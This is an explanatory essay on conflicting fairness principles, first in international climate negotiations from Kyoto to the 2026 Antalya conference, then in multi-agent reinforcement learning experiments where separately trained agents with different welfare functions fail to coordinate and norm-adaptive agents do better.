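Almost every country would gain if all countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions, but each would prefer that the others do most of the cutting. Governments have bargained over this for more than three decades, and they argue largely in terms of fairness. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, countries should act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", but the convention doesn't define how to measure either. Countries make decisions by consensus at the convention's yearly conferences, called COPs, so a determined government can block a decision, as A or B can by saying no.

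### What each principle would require

Arguments about fairness in climate negotiations mostly rely on six principles. Under historical responsibility, countries pay for cuts in proportion to what they have emitted over a long period. The polluter-pays rule in its simplest form counts only current emissions. Ability to pay makes a country's cost proportional to its income. Equal emissions per person divides the world's permitted emissions among countries in proportion to their populations. Grandfathering lets each country keep its existing share of emissions, so all countries cut by the same percentage. The right to development excuses poor countries from paying until their incomes reach some level.

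Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, calculated the costs that most of these principles would have imposed in 2020 on the EU, the United States, Russia and a bloc of developing countries (including China) if the world had cut its emissions by 15%. The total cost, about $53 billion, was the same under every principle because countries could trade emission allowances.

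The researchers' projections and formulas also give each party's allowance, which the table compares with what the party would have emitted without any climate policy. The last row adds an exemption described in an earlier version of the study, *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*. Under this exemption, developing countries get enough allowances to pay for their own cuts by selling the spare ones, and all other countries share the rest in proportion to their existing emissions.

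| Principle | EU | United States | Russia | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | −15% | −15% | −15% | −15% |
| Polluter pays, current emissions | −12% | −14% | −18% | −17% |
| Historical responsibility since 1860 | −17% | −16% | −20% | −14% |
| Ability to pay | −14% | −13% | −16% | −17% |
| Equal emissions per person | −56% | −82% | −73% | +42% |
| Grandfathering, developing countries exempt | −20% | −20% | −20% | −10% |

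The United States would have paid 0.06% of its GDP under ability to pay and 0.69% under equal emissions per person, while the developing countries would have gained 0.42% of their GDP under equal emissions per person. The results for equal emissions per person stand out because it redistributes the allowances themselves, which would have been worth more than twelve times the cost of the cuts at the assumed price of $80 per tonne of carbon. Historical responsibility and ability to pay redistribute only that cost, so their results would differ more from each other if the cuts were deeper.

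If each of the four parties claimed its allowance under whichever principle favored it most, the claims would total 10.1 billion tonnes of carbon, above the global limit of 8.3 billion. Most of the excess comes from the developing countries' claim to equal emissions per person. If they instead claimed their allowance under historical responsibility, and the rest of the world also chose the principle that favored it most, the total would exceed the limit by only about 2%.

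These projections date from 2005, so the figures are useful only for comparing the principles, and even that comparison depends on details of the calculation. The ability-to-pay principle costs the United States little because the projections assume rapid growth in developing countries. The American share would have been much larger based on incomes at the time of the study. Grandfathering can also enter a calculation without being stated. Robiou du Pont (2023) notes in *Effects of emissions allocations and ambition assessments immediately based on equity* that most studies of fair national targets start each country's path at its current emissions. A country that emits far more than its equal share would then keep much of the excess for years, even in a study that aims at equal emissions per person.

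### Which principles governments accept

Ringius, Torvanger and Underdal (2000), in *Burden Differentiation*, looked for principles that governments invoke often and rarely dispute. They identified equal obligations, equity and exemption, though they call the evidence scant. Negotiators usually start from equal obligations, such as the same percentage cut for everyone, and whoever wants something else has to justify it. When countries are too different for that to seem fair, negotiators turn to equity, which makes obligations proportional to something relevant, such as a country's part in causing the problem.

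Ringius and colleagues doubt that any single principle could win enough support. In the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments made seventeen specific proposals for emissions targets that differed by country. Some used income per person or historical responsibility, and others used a country's dependence on fossil fuels. Measures reflecting equal emissions per person or the polluter-pays principle had fairly broad support.

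Governments can therefore agree that a principle is legitimate and still disagree about how much weight it should have. *Fairness in the Eyes of Parties to the Paris Agreement* (2017) describes considerable disagreement over how to interpret and weight responsibility, capability and the rights or needs of poor countries. A and B would have the same problem if they agreed that B's limit of 80 hours matters but disagreed about how much it should reduce B's share.

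### Who favours which principle

In 2004 Lange and colleagues sent a survey to about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, asking which principles they expected the four parties to support. They received 230 replies, and about 18% of the respondents who described their role had negotiated at a COP. The survey therefore measures how people in the field saw each party's position, which may differ from what its government thought.

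The positions that survey respondents attributed to the EU matched its interests exactly. Of the four principles in the survey, polluter pays was the cheapest for the EU, followed by ability to pay, grandfathering and equal emissions per person. The share of respondents who expected strong EU support fell in the same order, from 78% to 56%, 51% and 40%. Yet only about 63% named self-interest as an important reason for the EU's position, compared with 86% to 94% for the other parties.

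A principle's cost also predicted how strongly respondents thought Russia and the United States supported it. But equal emissions per person costs the EU, Russia and the United States at least five times as much as any of the other three principles, which all cost nearly the same. So the statistical result mostly reflects resistance to that one principle.

Lange and colleagues found no significant link between what a principle would cost developing countries and how strongly respondents expected those countries to support it. Respondents expected them to support ability to pay and polluter pays about as strongly as equal emissions per person, although only the last would have earned them money. The researchers suggest that respondents may have had historical emissions in mind, or that developing countries are too varied to have one interest.

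Respondents judged their own side's position more charitably. Among those from the EU, 97% attributed the developing countries' position to self-interest, compared with 75% of those from developing countries. For the EU's position, the figures were 52% among EU respondents and 71% among those from developing countries. A government that believes it holds its principle sincerely may therefore still have trouble convincing others.

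Ordinary citizens also favour principles that suit their country. In *A Fair Share*, Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues (2010) surveyed 909 people in the United States and 1,264 in four Chinese cities in November and December 2009. Respondents chose between rules for sharing the cost of a 60% cut in world emissions. Americans most liked the rule based on current emissions, which Chinese respondents liked least. Chinese respondents most liked the rule based on historical emissions. Under the current-emissions rule, countries like the United States would pay 42% of the cost and the group that includes China would pay 40%. Under the historical rule, they would pay 67% and 18%.

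Each option included a separate cost to the respondent's own household, which varied independently of the rule, so people could not save money by picking the rule that was cheaper for their country. Loyalty to the country or a sincere but biased sense of fairness would explain their choices better than concern for their own bills. Cost to the country doesn't fully explain the choices, because Americans disliked equal emissions per person even more than historical responsibility, even though historical responsibility would have cost their country more. The Chinese sample was unusually well educated, with 43% holding a university degree.

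### From binding targets to national pledges

The Kyoto Protocol avoided the need for a single formula by having only industrialised countries accept binding targets. The United States never ratified it, and according to Lange and colleagues, a major official reason was that key developing countries were not participating meaningfully.

The division between industrialised and other countries lasted longer in people's ideas of fairness than in the treaties. *Fairness in the climate negotiations* (Tørstad and Sælen, 2017) analyses the position documents that governments submitted before the Paris Agreement of 2015. The best predictor of which fairness principles a country supported was whether the 1992 convention lists it as industrialised. The list may have shaped what governments consider fair, or governments may have been defending the privileges and duties it assigned.

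At Copenhagen in December 2009, governments again failed to agree on binding targets and instead reached an accord under which countries volunteered their own cuts until 2020. Carlsson and colleagues, who surveyed Americans and Chinese at about that time, think the two groups' opposed preferences may help explain such failures. Their data can't establish that, since governments had many other reasons to avoid binding targets.

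The Paris Agreement made national pledges the normal procedure. Each country chooses its own target and explains why it is fair, and no rule requires the pledges to add up to the cuts the world needs. If A and B worked this way, each would state how many hours it intends to use and why, and the deal would stand even though the total came to 152. Incompatible principles then no longer prevent an agreement, but emissions above the limit still cause more warming.

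Some researchers consider this the best available approach. Underdal and Wei (2015), in *Distributive Fairness*, argue that a search for a single fairness formula will probably fail and that negotiators should recognise a limited range of legitimate interpretations. But the dispute has continued. Anderson, Bernauer and Balietti (2017), in *Effects of fairness principles on willingness to pay for climate change mitigation*, observe that governments still invoke capacity and historical responsibility under the new system. Li, Pelz and colleagues (2025), in *A principle-based framework to determine countries’ fair warming contributions*, describe agreement on how to divide the effort as elusive.

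### Money and fossil fuels, 2024 to 2026

Much of the argument over fair shares has since moved to money. In Baku in November 2024, governments set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035 for developing countries, with developed countries taking the lead. Developing countries had asked for far more. The goal does not settle how much each donor should pay.

At the next conference, in Belém in November 2025, countries committed to tripling finance for adaptation (protection against the effects of warming) by 2035. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that a year later, at Antalya, they couldn't agree on the baseline. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) mentions a proposed target of $120 billion, three times a baseline of $40 billion. A baseline of $30 billion would give a target of only $90 billion. Governments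 had agreed on a formula but not on the numbers to put into it, like two agents who both want equality but measure it in different units.

The Antalya conference ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without its planned overall declaration, the Antalya Pact. The EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the draft, which didn't mention fossil fuels although countries had committed at Dubai in 2023 to move away from them. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a small group had blocked language on fossil fuels and a majority refused a text without it.

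Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out. In their account, many developing countries were willing to adopt the text despite its weakness on finance. But the Marshall Islands and Panama also objected to it, so the dispute was not simply between rich and poor countries.

Antalya is only weak evidence that incompatible ideas of fairness cause breakdown. The final dispute was mainly about fossil fuels, and oil exporters have economic reasons to resist language against fossil fuels, whatever their views on fairness. The countries that rejected the pact may also have considered it worse than no pact, in which case there was no mutually beneficial deal to reach.

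The talks did produce other agreements, covering 36 agenda items by the presidency's count, including climate finance and adaptation (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). But many of the decisions had little content. The Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi, considered the outcome on finance largely procedural (Down To Earth, *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues*, 2026). Developing countries had wanted a two-year programme centred on the finance that developed countries owe under the Paris Agreement.

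### Whether the appeals to fairness are sincere

Lange and colleagues assume that governments use fairness language to cover their interests, and most of their results fit this assumption. They acknowledge that the results would also fit an unconscious bias, the kind that laboratory experiments find in people who take sides in a dispute. A government with such a bias would sincerely believe in a principle that happens to cost it little.

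Ringius and colleagues suggest checking whether governments respect a norm when it works against them. This seems like a good test, and the EU appears to pass it. Respondents saw the EU as a strong supporter of exempting poor countries, which would raise the EU's own costs. But the exemption would cost the United States and Russia much more.

The earlier version of the study by Lange and colleagues includes a model of why that matters. In the model, each party's share of the gain depends on its bargaining power, and an accepted fairness principle moves the shares towards the division it recommends. Suppose three parties would split a gain 20:20:60 on bargaining power alone, and a principle recommends 19:60:21. The first party should still support the principle, at least a little, because the principle weakens the strongest party so much that the first party's share rises above 20%. With only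 two parties, a party benefits from supporting a principle only if the principle recommends a larger share than that party would otherwise get. In talks among many countries, then, a government may be acting strategically even when it backs a principle that seems to go against its interests.

Another approach is to hide who benefits. Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011), in *Behind the veil of ignorance*, found that students in the United States and China considered a division of climate costs fair when it suited their own country. They also gave students a disguised version of the problem. If two groups disagree about the open version but agree about the disguised one, their disagreement comes from knowing which side they are on. If they still disagree, they probably hold different principles. Carlsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Dannenberg and others in which climate negotiators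 played a simple game unrelated to climate. The negotiators disliked inequality to a degree that didn't differ significantly between regions, so their opposing positions in the talks probably don't come from different personal attitudes to inequality.

These tests can reveal bias but not whether it is deliberate. Changes in governments' positions over time could help show this. China's share of historical emissions rises as it keeps emitting, so the principle of historical responsibility becomes less favorable to it each year. A government that uses the principle tactically should drop it once another favors it more, while one that believes in it should be slower to switch. Researchers could look for such changes by comparing governments' position documents across several decades.

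A more direct test would offer a government two proposals that cost it the same but rest on different principles. A purely strategic government would care only about how each might affect later talks. The survey by Lange and colleagues comes close to this for the United States, where ability to pay would cost 0.056% of GDP, polluter pays 0.062% and grandfathering 0.072%. Respondents expected strong American support for ability to pay in 30% of cases, for polluter pays in 41% and for grandfathering in 61%. This is the opposite of the order that cost predicts, so cost alone evidently doesn't explain the preference. But grandfathering would also have required cuts from developing countries, which the United States was demanding at the time, so the preference could reflect a sincere belief in equal effort or a wish to hold back economic competitors.

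## Separately trained agents and policies that can switch norms

It is hard to tell from climate talks whether clashing principles cause failure, because researchers can't choose what a government considers fair. When they train their own agents, they can set each agent's fairness rule and observe how the agents interact. Stastny and colleagues presented experiments of this kind at two workshops of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Methods that reliably produced cooperation in simpler games failed in bargaining problems when the agents followed different rules. Agents that could switch rules did much better.

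### Training apart and meeting later

Two principals, such as companies, each train an agent by reinforcement learning and deploy it without coordinating. During training, the agent tries actions and adjusts its policy, its way of choosing actions, to earn more reward. Self-play tests an agent with its partner from the same training run, and cross-play tests it with an agent from a separate run.

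A good score in self-play can be misleading, because agents may do much worse with partners from other training runs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a minimal example, in which two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match and 0 if they don't. One training run may settle on the symbol 0 and another on the symbol 1. Both runs reach a perfect score, but an agent from one scores 0 with an agent from the other. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a similar problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Agents trained with one method averaged 23.98 points in three-player games with partners from their own run, and 17.36 with partners from other runs.

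In a bargaining problem, unlike one where the agents only need to send the same symbol, the principals care which outcome the agents coordinate on, and each may have trained its agent to hold out for a particular one. Stastny and colleagues therefore separate cross-play between agents trained on the same welfare function from cross-play between agents trained on different ones. Failures between agents with the same welfare function measure ordinary miscoordination, and any additional failures between agents with different welfare functions come from that difference.

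### Two dilemmas and two bargaining games

Earlier research on cooperation between learning agents mostly used social dilemmas, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players in these games are tempted to defect, but they have no reason to disagree about what cooperation means. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) explicitly assumes that every fully cooperative pair of policies divides the gains in the same way, and leaves the choice among several divisions to future work.

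Stastny and colleagues studied two asymmetric bargaining problems, one of which is also a social dilemma, and used two other social dilemmas as controls.

| Game | Temptation to defect | Dispute over how to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | no |
| Coin Game | yes | no |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | no | yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | yes | yes |

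In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins. Each player earns 1 point for any coin it collects. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so their combined score falls by 1. In the cooperative outcome, each player collects only coins of its own colour.

The repeated concert game uses the unequal payoffs, (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky. Neither player gains by going to a different concert from the other, so agents fail here because they don't settle on the same concert.

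The asymmetric Coin Game combines both difficulties. Two coins appear at a time. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. The players' total payoff is highest if both always go for the Cooperation coin, but one player then benefits more than the other. Under a welfare function that also gives weight to equality, the player who benefits less can sometimes take a Disagreement coin without retaliation.

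### Two ways of learning to cooperate

Stastny and colleagues tested two learning methods, one with an explicit welfare function and one without. The one without is LOLA, introduced by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings, and two such learners usually end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A LOLA learner takes into account that the other agent is learning too. If V₁ is the first agent's expected return and θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policy parameters, an ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA learner adjusts it to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the other agent's next learning update. This gives it a reason to behave in ways that lead the other agent to learn to cooperate. Two LOLA learners end up playing tit-for-tat,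 in which each copies the other's last move. Each agent still pursues only its own reward, so how a pair divides the gains emerges from training.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), uses self-play to train a cooperative policy, which maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and a defecting policy. Once deployed, the agent follows the cooperative policy and tracks how much its partner has gained in total by departing from it. If the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes its partner for enough turns that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperating.

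Stastny and colleagues generalised this to amTFT(w), in which the cooperative policy maximises any chosen welfare function w. They replaced the defecting policy with one that minimises the other player's reward. They trained some agents on the utilitarian function and others on an inequity-averse function, which is the sum of rewards minus a penalty for the gap between the two players' recent rewards. In the concert game, the utilitarian agents favour Bach and the inequity-averse agents favour Stravinsky.

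Suppose A and B divide 120 new machine hours every day. A uses amTFT with the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and claims 72 hours, while B always claims the 80 hours that equal gains would give it. The claims total more than 120 hours, so B earns 0 points a day instead of the 48 it would earn under A's rule. Since B has gained nothing by departing from A's rule, A detects no defection and keeps claiming 72 hours, and both continue to get nothing.

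If B can instead run its jobs for 80 hours and leave A the other 40, it earns 32 points more than A's rule allows. A treats this as defection and blocks the machine the next day, so B loses 48 points. When A returns to its own rule, B takes 80 hours again, because B's rule allows it. Stastny and colleagues saw both patterns. In the concert game, amTFT agents didn't interpret a clash of welfare functions as defection and had no way to react to it. In the asymmetric Coin Game, they punished partners that were following a different impartial rule.

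### Cooperation in the dilemmas, breakdown in the bargaining games

Measuring success in these games is awkward, because any single welfare function would take sides. Stastny and colleagues therefore list the welfare functions used in an experiment, and calculate for each how far the outcome gets from no cooperation (0) to the best that function could achieve (1). The outcome's score is the highest of these numbers:

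score = highest over w of (w(outcome) − w(no cooperation)) / (best possible w − w(no cooperation))

When the utilitarian and egalitarian rules are on the list, giving A all 120 machine hours scores 1, and so does splitting the gains equally. Incompatible claims that leave both agents with nothing score 0. The Nash division scores only 0.75, although an agent that follows the Nash rule would consider it ideal. The measure is therefore neutral only between the rules on the list.

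In the two social dilemmas, agents from separate training runs typically kept cooperating. In the two bargaining games, cross-play scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives the average payoffs for the concert game over 40 training runs.

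| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| amTFT, both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse, same or different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one utilitarian and one inequity-averse | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |

The zeros for mismatched amTFT agents follow almost directly from the design, because one agent learned to go to Bach, the other learned to go to Stravinsky, and neither could switch. This illustrates the problem but doesn't show how likely it is to arise.

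The LOLA results are better evidence because nobody gave these agents different rules. The same algorithm produced pairs that always chose Bach, pairs that always chose Stravinsky and pairs that alternated, roughly matching the utilitarian, inequity-averse and Nash outcomes. When paired with each other, agents from different runs earned about half as much as agents from the same run. Developers who have never thought about fairness could therefore still produce agents with incompatible norms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, every LOLA pair from different runs cooperated.

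An agent given an explicit rule may not follow it. In the published experiments, training on the utilitarian function in the concert game sometimes produced pairs that settled on the egalitarian outcome, and the researchers discarded these runs. If they had kept them, agents with the same stated welfare function would presumably have clashed more often.

The LOLA results for the asymmetric Coin Game are less informative. Most runs ended near the egalitarian outcome, and the researchers labelled those a little closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian" for the comparison. Since the two groups behaved similarly, pairs with different labels failed only slightly more often than pairs with the same label.

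### What it means to switch norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* defines a norm for two players in three parts: policies that comply with the norm (normative policies), a test that each player applies to everything it has observed to judge whether someone has deviated, and punishment policies. A policy is compatible with the norm if, after every possible history, it follows a normative policy when the test finds no deviation and a punishment policy when it does. A norm for the daily machine hours might be that A uses 72 hours and B uses 48, that using more counts as a deviation, and that the other agent responds by blocking the machine for a day. In the concert game, one norm is that both players always choose Bach, and each keeps choosing Bach if the other doesn't.

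A policy is norm-adaptive if it always acts compatibly with the norm that a given function assigns to the current history. The function assigns every history a norm from a set of at least two, and each norm in the set is assigned to at least one history.

This definition is permissive enough to include a policy that plays Bach for ten rounds and Stravinsky ever after, regardless of what the other player does. A policy can resolve a disagreement only if its choice of norm depends on the other agent's behavior. Norms can also govern how to switch between norms, as Stastny and colleagues note, and agents could disagree about those too.

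Their example of a useful norm-adaptive policy is amTFT(W), where W is a set of acceptable welfare functions:

1. The agent picks one welfare function from W, at random or by preference, and plays the cooperative policy for it.
2. It checks whether the other agent is merely following a different welfare function. If so, it draws again from W.
3. If it detects actual defection, it punishes as amTFT(w) does.

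Checking for another norm before looking for defection prevents the agent from punishing a partner for having a different idea of fairness.

Suppose A accepts both the Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules, while B accepts only equal gains. On the first day, A claims 72 hours and B claims 80, so both get nothing. A recognises that B's claim follows equal gains and draws a rule again, with an even chance of each. If it draws equal gains, it claims 40 hours and they reach a deal. If not, it draws again the next day. On average, the agents lose two days before they agree.

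Adopting B's rule at once would be quicker for A if B were rigid. But if B were equally flexible and adopted A's rule at the same time, A would claim 40 hours and B would claim 48. The next day they would both switch back, and they would never settle on the same rule. Drawing at random breaks this cycle, and the two agents would again have two mismatched days on average. That average grows with the number of rules. If both accepted all four rules in the first section's table and drew each with equal probability, they would have four mismatched days on average. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent with a long list should favour the rules its partner is more likely to follow.

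Two agents that meet only once cannot adjust in later rounds. For agents that can communicate, the working draft describes a procedure in which each announces, before play begins, the set of welfare functions it accepts. If the sets overlap, the agents pick one function at random from the overlap and play by it. If both accept the utilitarian and the inequity-averse function in the concert game, they get (3, 1.5) on average, the same as with a fair coin toss. According to the draft, the agents would prefer different odds for the random choice, which creates another bargaining problem.

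### Results for agents with more than one rule

In the concert game, average payoffs for amTFT(W) agents came close to the best achievable, and coordination failed only when the two agents had no welfare function in common. A table in the appendix of the published study gives the scores for the asymmetric Coin Game, with the rules one player accepts in the rows and those the other accepts in the columns.

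| | Utilitarian | Inequity-averse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different rules scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles and 0.92 in the other, and the game's design suggests why. If the player who benefits more from the Cooperation coins is utilitarian and its partner is inequity-averse, the partner sometimes takes a Disagreement coin as compensation. The utilitarian player's rule doesn't allow this, so it punishes its partner, and cooperation collapses.

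If the roles are reversed, the row player would tolerate its partner taking some Disagreement coins, but the utilitarian partner doesn't take any. Neither player gains more than the other's rule allows, so neither punishes. They keep collecting Cooperation coins, which is close to the best outcome on the utilitarian measure.

The machine-hours example has the same asymmetry. A and B claim too much when each has the rule that favours it, and too little when they swap rules. In the concert game, however, mismatched amTFT agents got nothing in either arrangement. When each player's rule favours the other, the first player goes to Stravinsky and the second to Bach, so each ends up alone at the concert the other prefers. Whether such a mismatch is harmless therefore depends on whether the game lets agents combine modest claims or requires them to make the same choice.

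Making one agent flexible recovered most of the score lost in the bad arrangement. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when only the row player accepted both rules, and to 0.69 when only the column player did. This difference fits how the algorithms work. A flexible row player recognises its partner's norm and doesn't punish, while a rigid utilitarian row player punishes until the column player changes its rule.

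A flexible agent can also do slightly worse than a rigid one that happens to have the right rule. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, but the score fell to 0.69 when the column player also accepted the inequity-averse rule. This is probably because the flexible agent sometimes starts with that rule, which the utilitarian agent then punishes. Adding the utilitarian rule to an inequity-averse row player's list also lowered its scores, by between 0.04 and 0.07. These drops could be noise, and they are much smaller than the gains in the mismatched case. A flexible agent loses more when the other side takes advantage of its flexibility.

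### Limits of the experiments

Each agent knows the other's rewards exactly. An amTFT agent uses this knowledge in training and again after deployment, because it needs the rewards to calculate how much its partner has gained. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that real principals may have different models of the environment and reasons to misstate their preferences. They also assume that the two agents' rewards are in comparable units, which companies that train agents separately have no reason to ensure.

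The researchers wrote the short list of norms available to the agents and hard-coded the procedure for switching between them. According to the working draft, they chose the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions mainly because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them easily. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions remain untested as training goals.

Even when the rewards are known, an agent may not be able to tell whether another agent follows a different norm or is just self-interested. Equal gains gives B 80 machine hours, which is all it can use, so B would claim 80 hours in either case and A can't tell which motive it has. Watching B in other problems might help, since equal gains would sometimes give B less than its maximum, but an agent that sees only this one problem can't make that comparison.

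The games are also small. The concert game has two options, and the Coin Game is played on a simple grid. An agent in a commercial negotiation would have to infer its partner's norm from offers on many terms at once, and several norms might fit the same offers.

### Later work on unfamiliar partners

Reinforcement-learning research on partners from separate training runs has continued, mostly in games where all players share one goal. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) defines the aim, called zero-shot coordination, as finding learning rules that do well in cross-play between agents that share only minimal assumptions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presents an influential method that uses a game's known symmetries, such as interchangeable symbols, to keep agents from settling on arbitrary conventions. The *Off-Belief Learning* agents had a much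 smaller gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi, and the simplest version used no conventions.

These methods probably won't carry over to bargaining. A Hanabi player can play sensibly without any convention, but an agent that claims machine hours has to take a position on how to divide them. A split of 72 and 48 hours also differs from a split of 40 and 80 in more than its labels, so a symmetry couldn't remove the difference.

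Some separately trained agents coordinate well without special measures. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that driving agents from five independent runs performed about as well with agents from other runs as with agents from their own. But all five runs used the same training method, and drivers have a common interest in avoiding crashes. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) asks whether pairing runs that differ only in their random starting point is an adequate test, since implementation details can also vary. Agents from different companies would differ in far more than their starting points and implementation details.

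Work on partners that can adapt comes closer to norm-adaptive policies. An agent trained only against partners with fixed conventions learns to follow whatever convention it meets. *ConventionPlay* (2026) adds adaptive partners, so the agent learns to test whether its partner can switch to a better convention. It leads if the partner can switch and follows otherwise. This agent did at most 5% worse than leading methods when its partner had little ability to adapt, and increasingly better as the partner became more adaptive. *NestRL* (2026) similarly trains partner policies that adapt to a robot, then trains a robot against them.

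In both studies, the agents work towards the same goal, so they agree on which convention is better once they have found it. In a bargaining problem, the convention that is better for one agent is worse for the other, and two agents trained to lead a flexible partner might each wait for the other to follow. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving the two agents in *ConventionPlay* different rankings of the conventions and checking whether the advantage over simpler methods remains.

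Agents can also learn to accept conventions they don't prefer. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), Köster, Leibo and colleagues trained groups of agents with different preferences in the same environment. The agents established conventions and switched between them, sometimes against their own preferences when coordination required it. But these agents learned together, so they could adjust to each other in a way that agents trained separately and then deployed can't.

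*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) builds norms into the reward instead. In a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle, agents rewarded only for the task did poorly. Agents also rewarded for predictable behaviour, aligned values and awareness of who has the advantage did about as well as language models that followed the same principles. This supports giving agents a shared norm, but the experiment didn't pair agents that had learned conflicting norms.

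None of these later studies trains agents on competing welfare functions and then pairs them, so the 2021 experiments still seem to be the most direct test of normative disagreement in reinforcement learning. Those experiments cover only two rules in two small bargaining games.

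## Conceding to another idea of fairness without inviting exploitation

Agents that accept more than one rule of division reach agreement more often than agents that accept only one. But a flexible agent ends up following the rule of any partner that accepts only its own, which gives developers a reason to build inflexible agents. Stastny and colleagues call this a tradeoff between exploitability and robustness. Several proposals are meant to ease the tradeoff by having an agent concede in a way that doesn't reward a partner for refusing to compromise.

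### Rigid and flexible agents

Suppose the developers of A and B each decide before deployment which rules their agent will accept. A rigid agent accepts only the rule that favours it, which is Kalai-Smorodinsky for A and equal gains for B. A flexible agent accepts both. If both agents are flexible, they toss a coin to choose the rule.

| | B rigid | B flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A rigid** | 0, 0 | 144, 48 |
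| **A flexible** | 80, 80 | 112, 64 |

Each developer wants its agent to be rigid if the other agent is flexible, and flexible if the other is rigid. Game theorists call this a game of Chicken, after two drivers who head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Being rigid with a flexible partner earns A 144 points instead of 112, and B 80 instead of 64. If both agents are rigid, neither earns anything.

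In one equilibrium only A is rigid, and in another only B is. In a third, both developers choose at random, making A flexible 75% of the time and B about 71%. Both agents are then rigid in about 7% of cases, compared with about 18% when each could only insist or concede. The coin toss makes this outcome less likely, but developers still have an incentive to make their agents rigid.

Stastny and colleagues write that when a player adds a rule to its list and keeps the old one, both sides do at least as well as before. In this example, that holds if the partner is rigid, because A's flexibility turns (0, 0) into (80, 80), but not if the partner is flexible, because A's payoff drops from 144 points to 112.

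An agent can also be partly flexible, favoring its own rule without always insisting on it. This delays agreement only if its partner favors its own rule too. Suppose A and B divide 120 hours every day, and after each failed day both draw a rule at random until their draws match. If A draws its own rule 90% of the time and B draws evenly, they agree as quickly as if both drew evenly, and they settle on A's rule in 90% of cases. If B also draws its own rule 90% of the time, they lose 5.6 days on average instead of 2, and neither gets its own rule more often than if both drew evenly. If B always insists on its own rule, they lose 10 days on average, compared with 2 if A drew evenly.

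### The most that two unexploitable agents can get

Stastny and colleagues support the tradeoff with an argument in their appendix. They consider two rules, each with a pair of policies that follows it and forms an equilibrium. Player 1 then uses its policy from the pair that follows rule 1, and player 2 uses its policy from the pair that follows rule 2. The argument assumes that this mismatch is wasteful, so that some other outcome would help one player without hurting the other. If V₁ and V₂ are the players' payoffs, it begins with an inequality for each player i:

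Vᵢ(mismatch) ≤ min{Vᵢ(rule 1), Vᵢ(rule 2)}

When the players follow different rules, each does no better than it would if both followed the rule that is worse for it. Stastny and colleagues reason that otherwise a player would gain by switching policies, so one of the matching pairs of policies would not be an equilibrium.

Equilibrium implies something slightly weaker. If both players follow rule 2, player 1 can cause the mismatch by switching alone. Since it must not gain by doing so, its payoff in the mismatch is at most its payoff under rule 2. If both follow rule 1, only player 2 can cause the mismatch by switching alone, so that equilibrium limits player 2's payoff and says nothing about player 1's. The correct version is:

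V₁(mismatch) ≤ V₁(rule 2) and V₂(mismatch) ≤ V₂(rule 1)

A small game shows the difference. Its matching outcomes have the same payoffs as in the unequal concert game, but one of the mismatches has some value.

| | Player 2 egalitarian | Player 2 utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 egalitarian** | 2, 2 | 3, 0.5 |
| **Player 1 utilitarian** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |

Neither player gains by switching alone from (2, 2) or from (4, 1), so both are equilibria. When an egalitarian player 1 meets a utilitarian player 2, they get (3, 0.5), which is worse for both than (4, 1). The printed inequality limits player 1's payoff in this mismatch to 2, but the payoff is 3. The corrected limit is 4.

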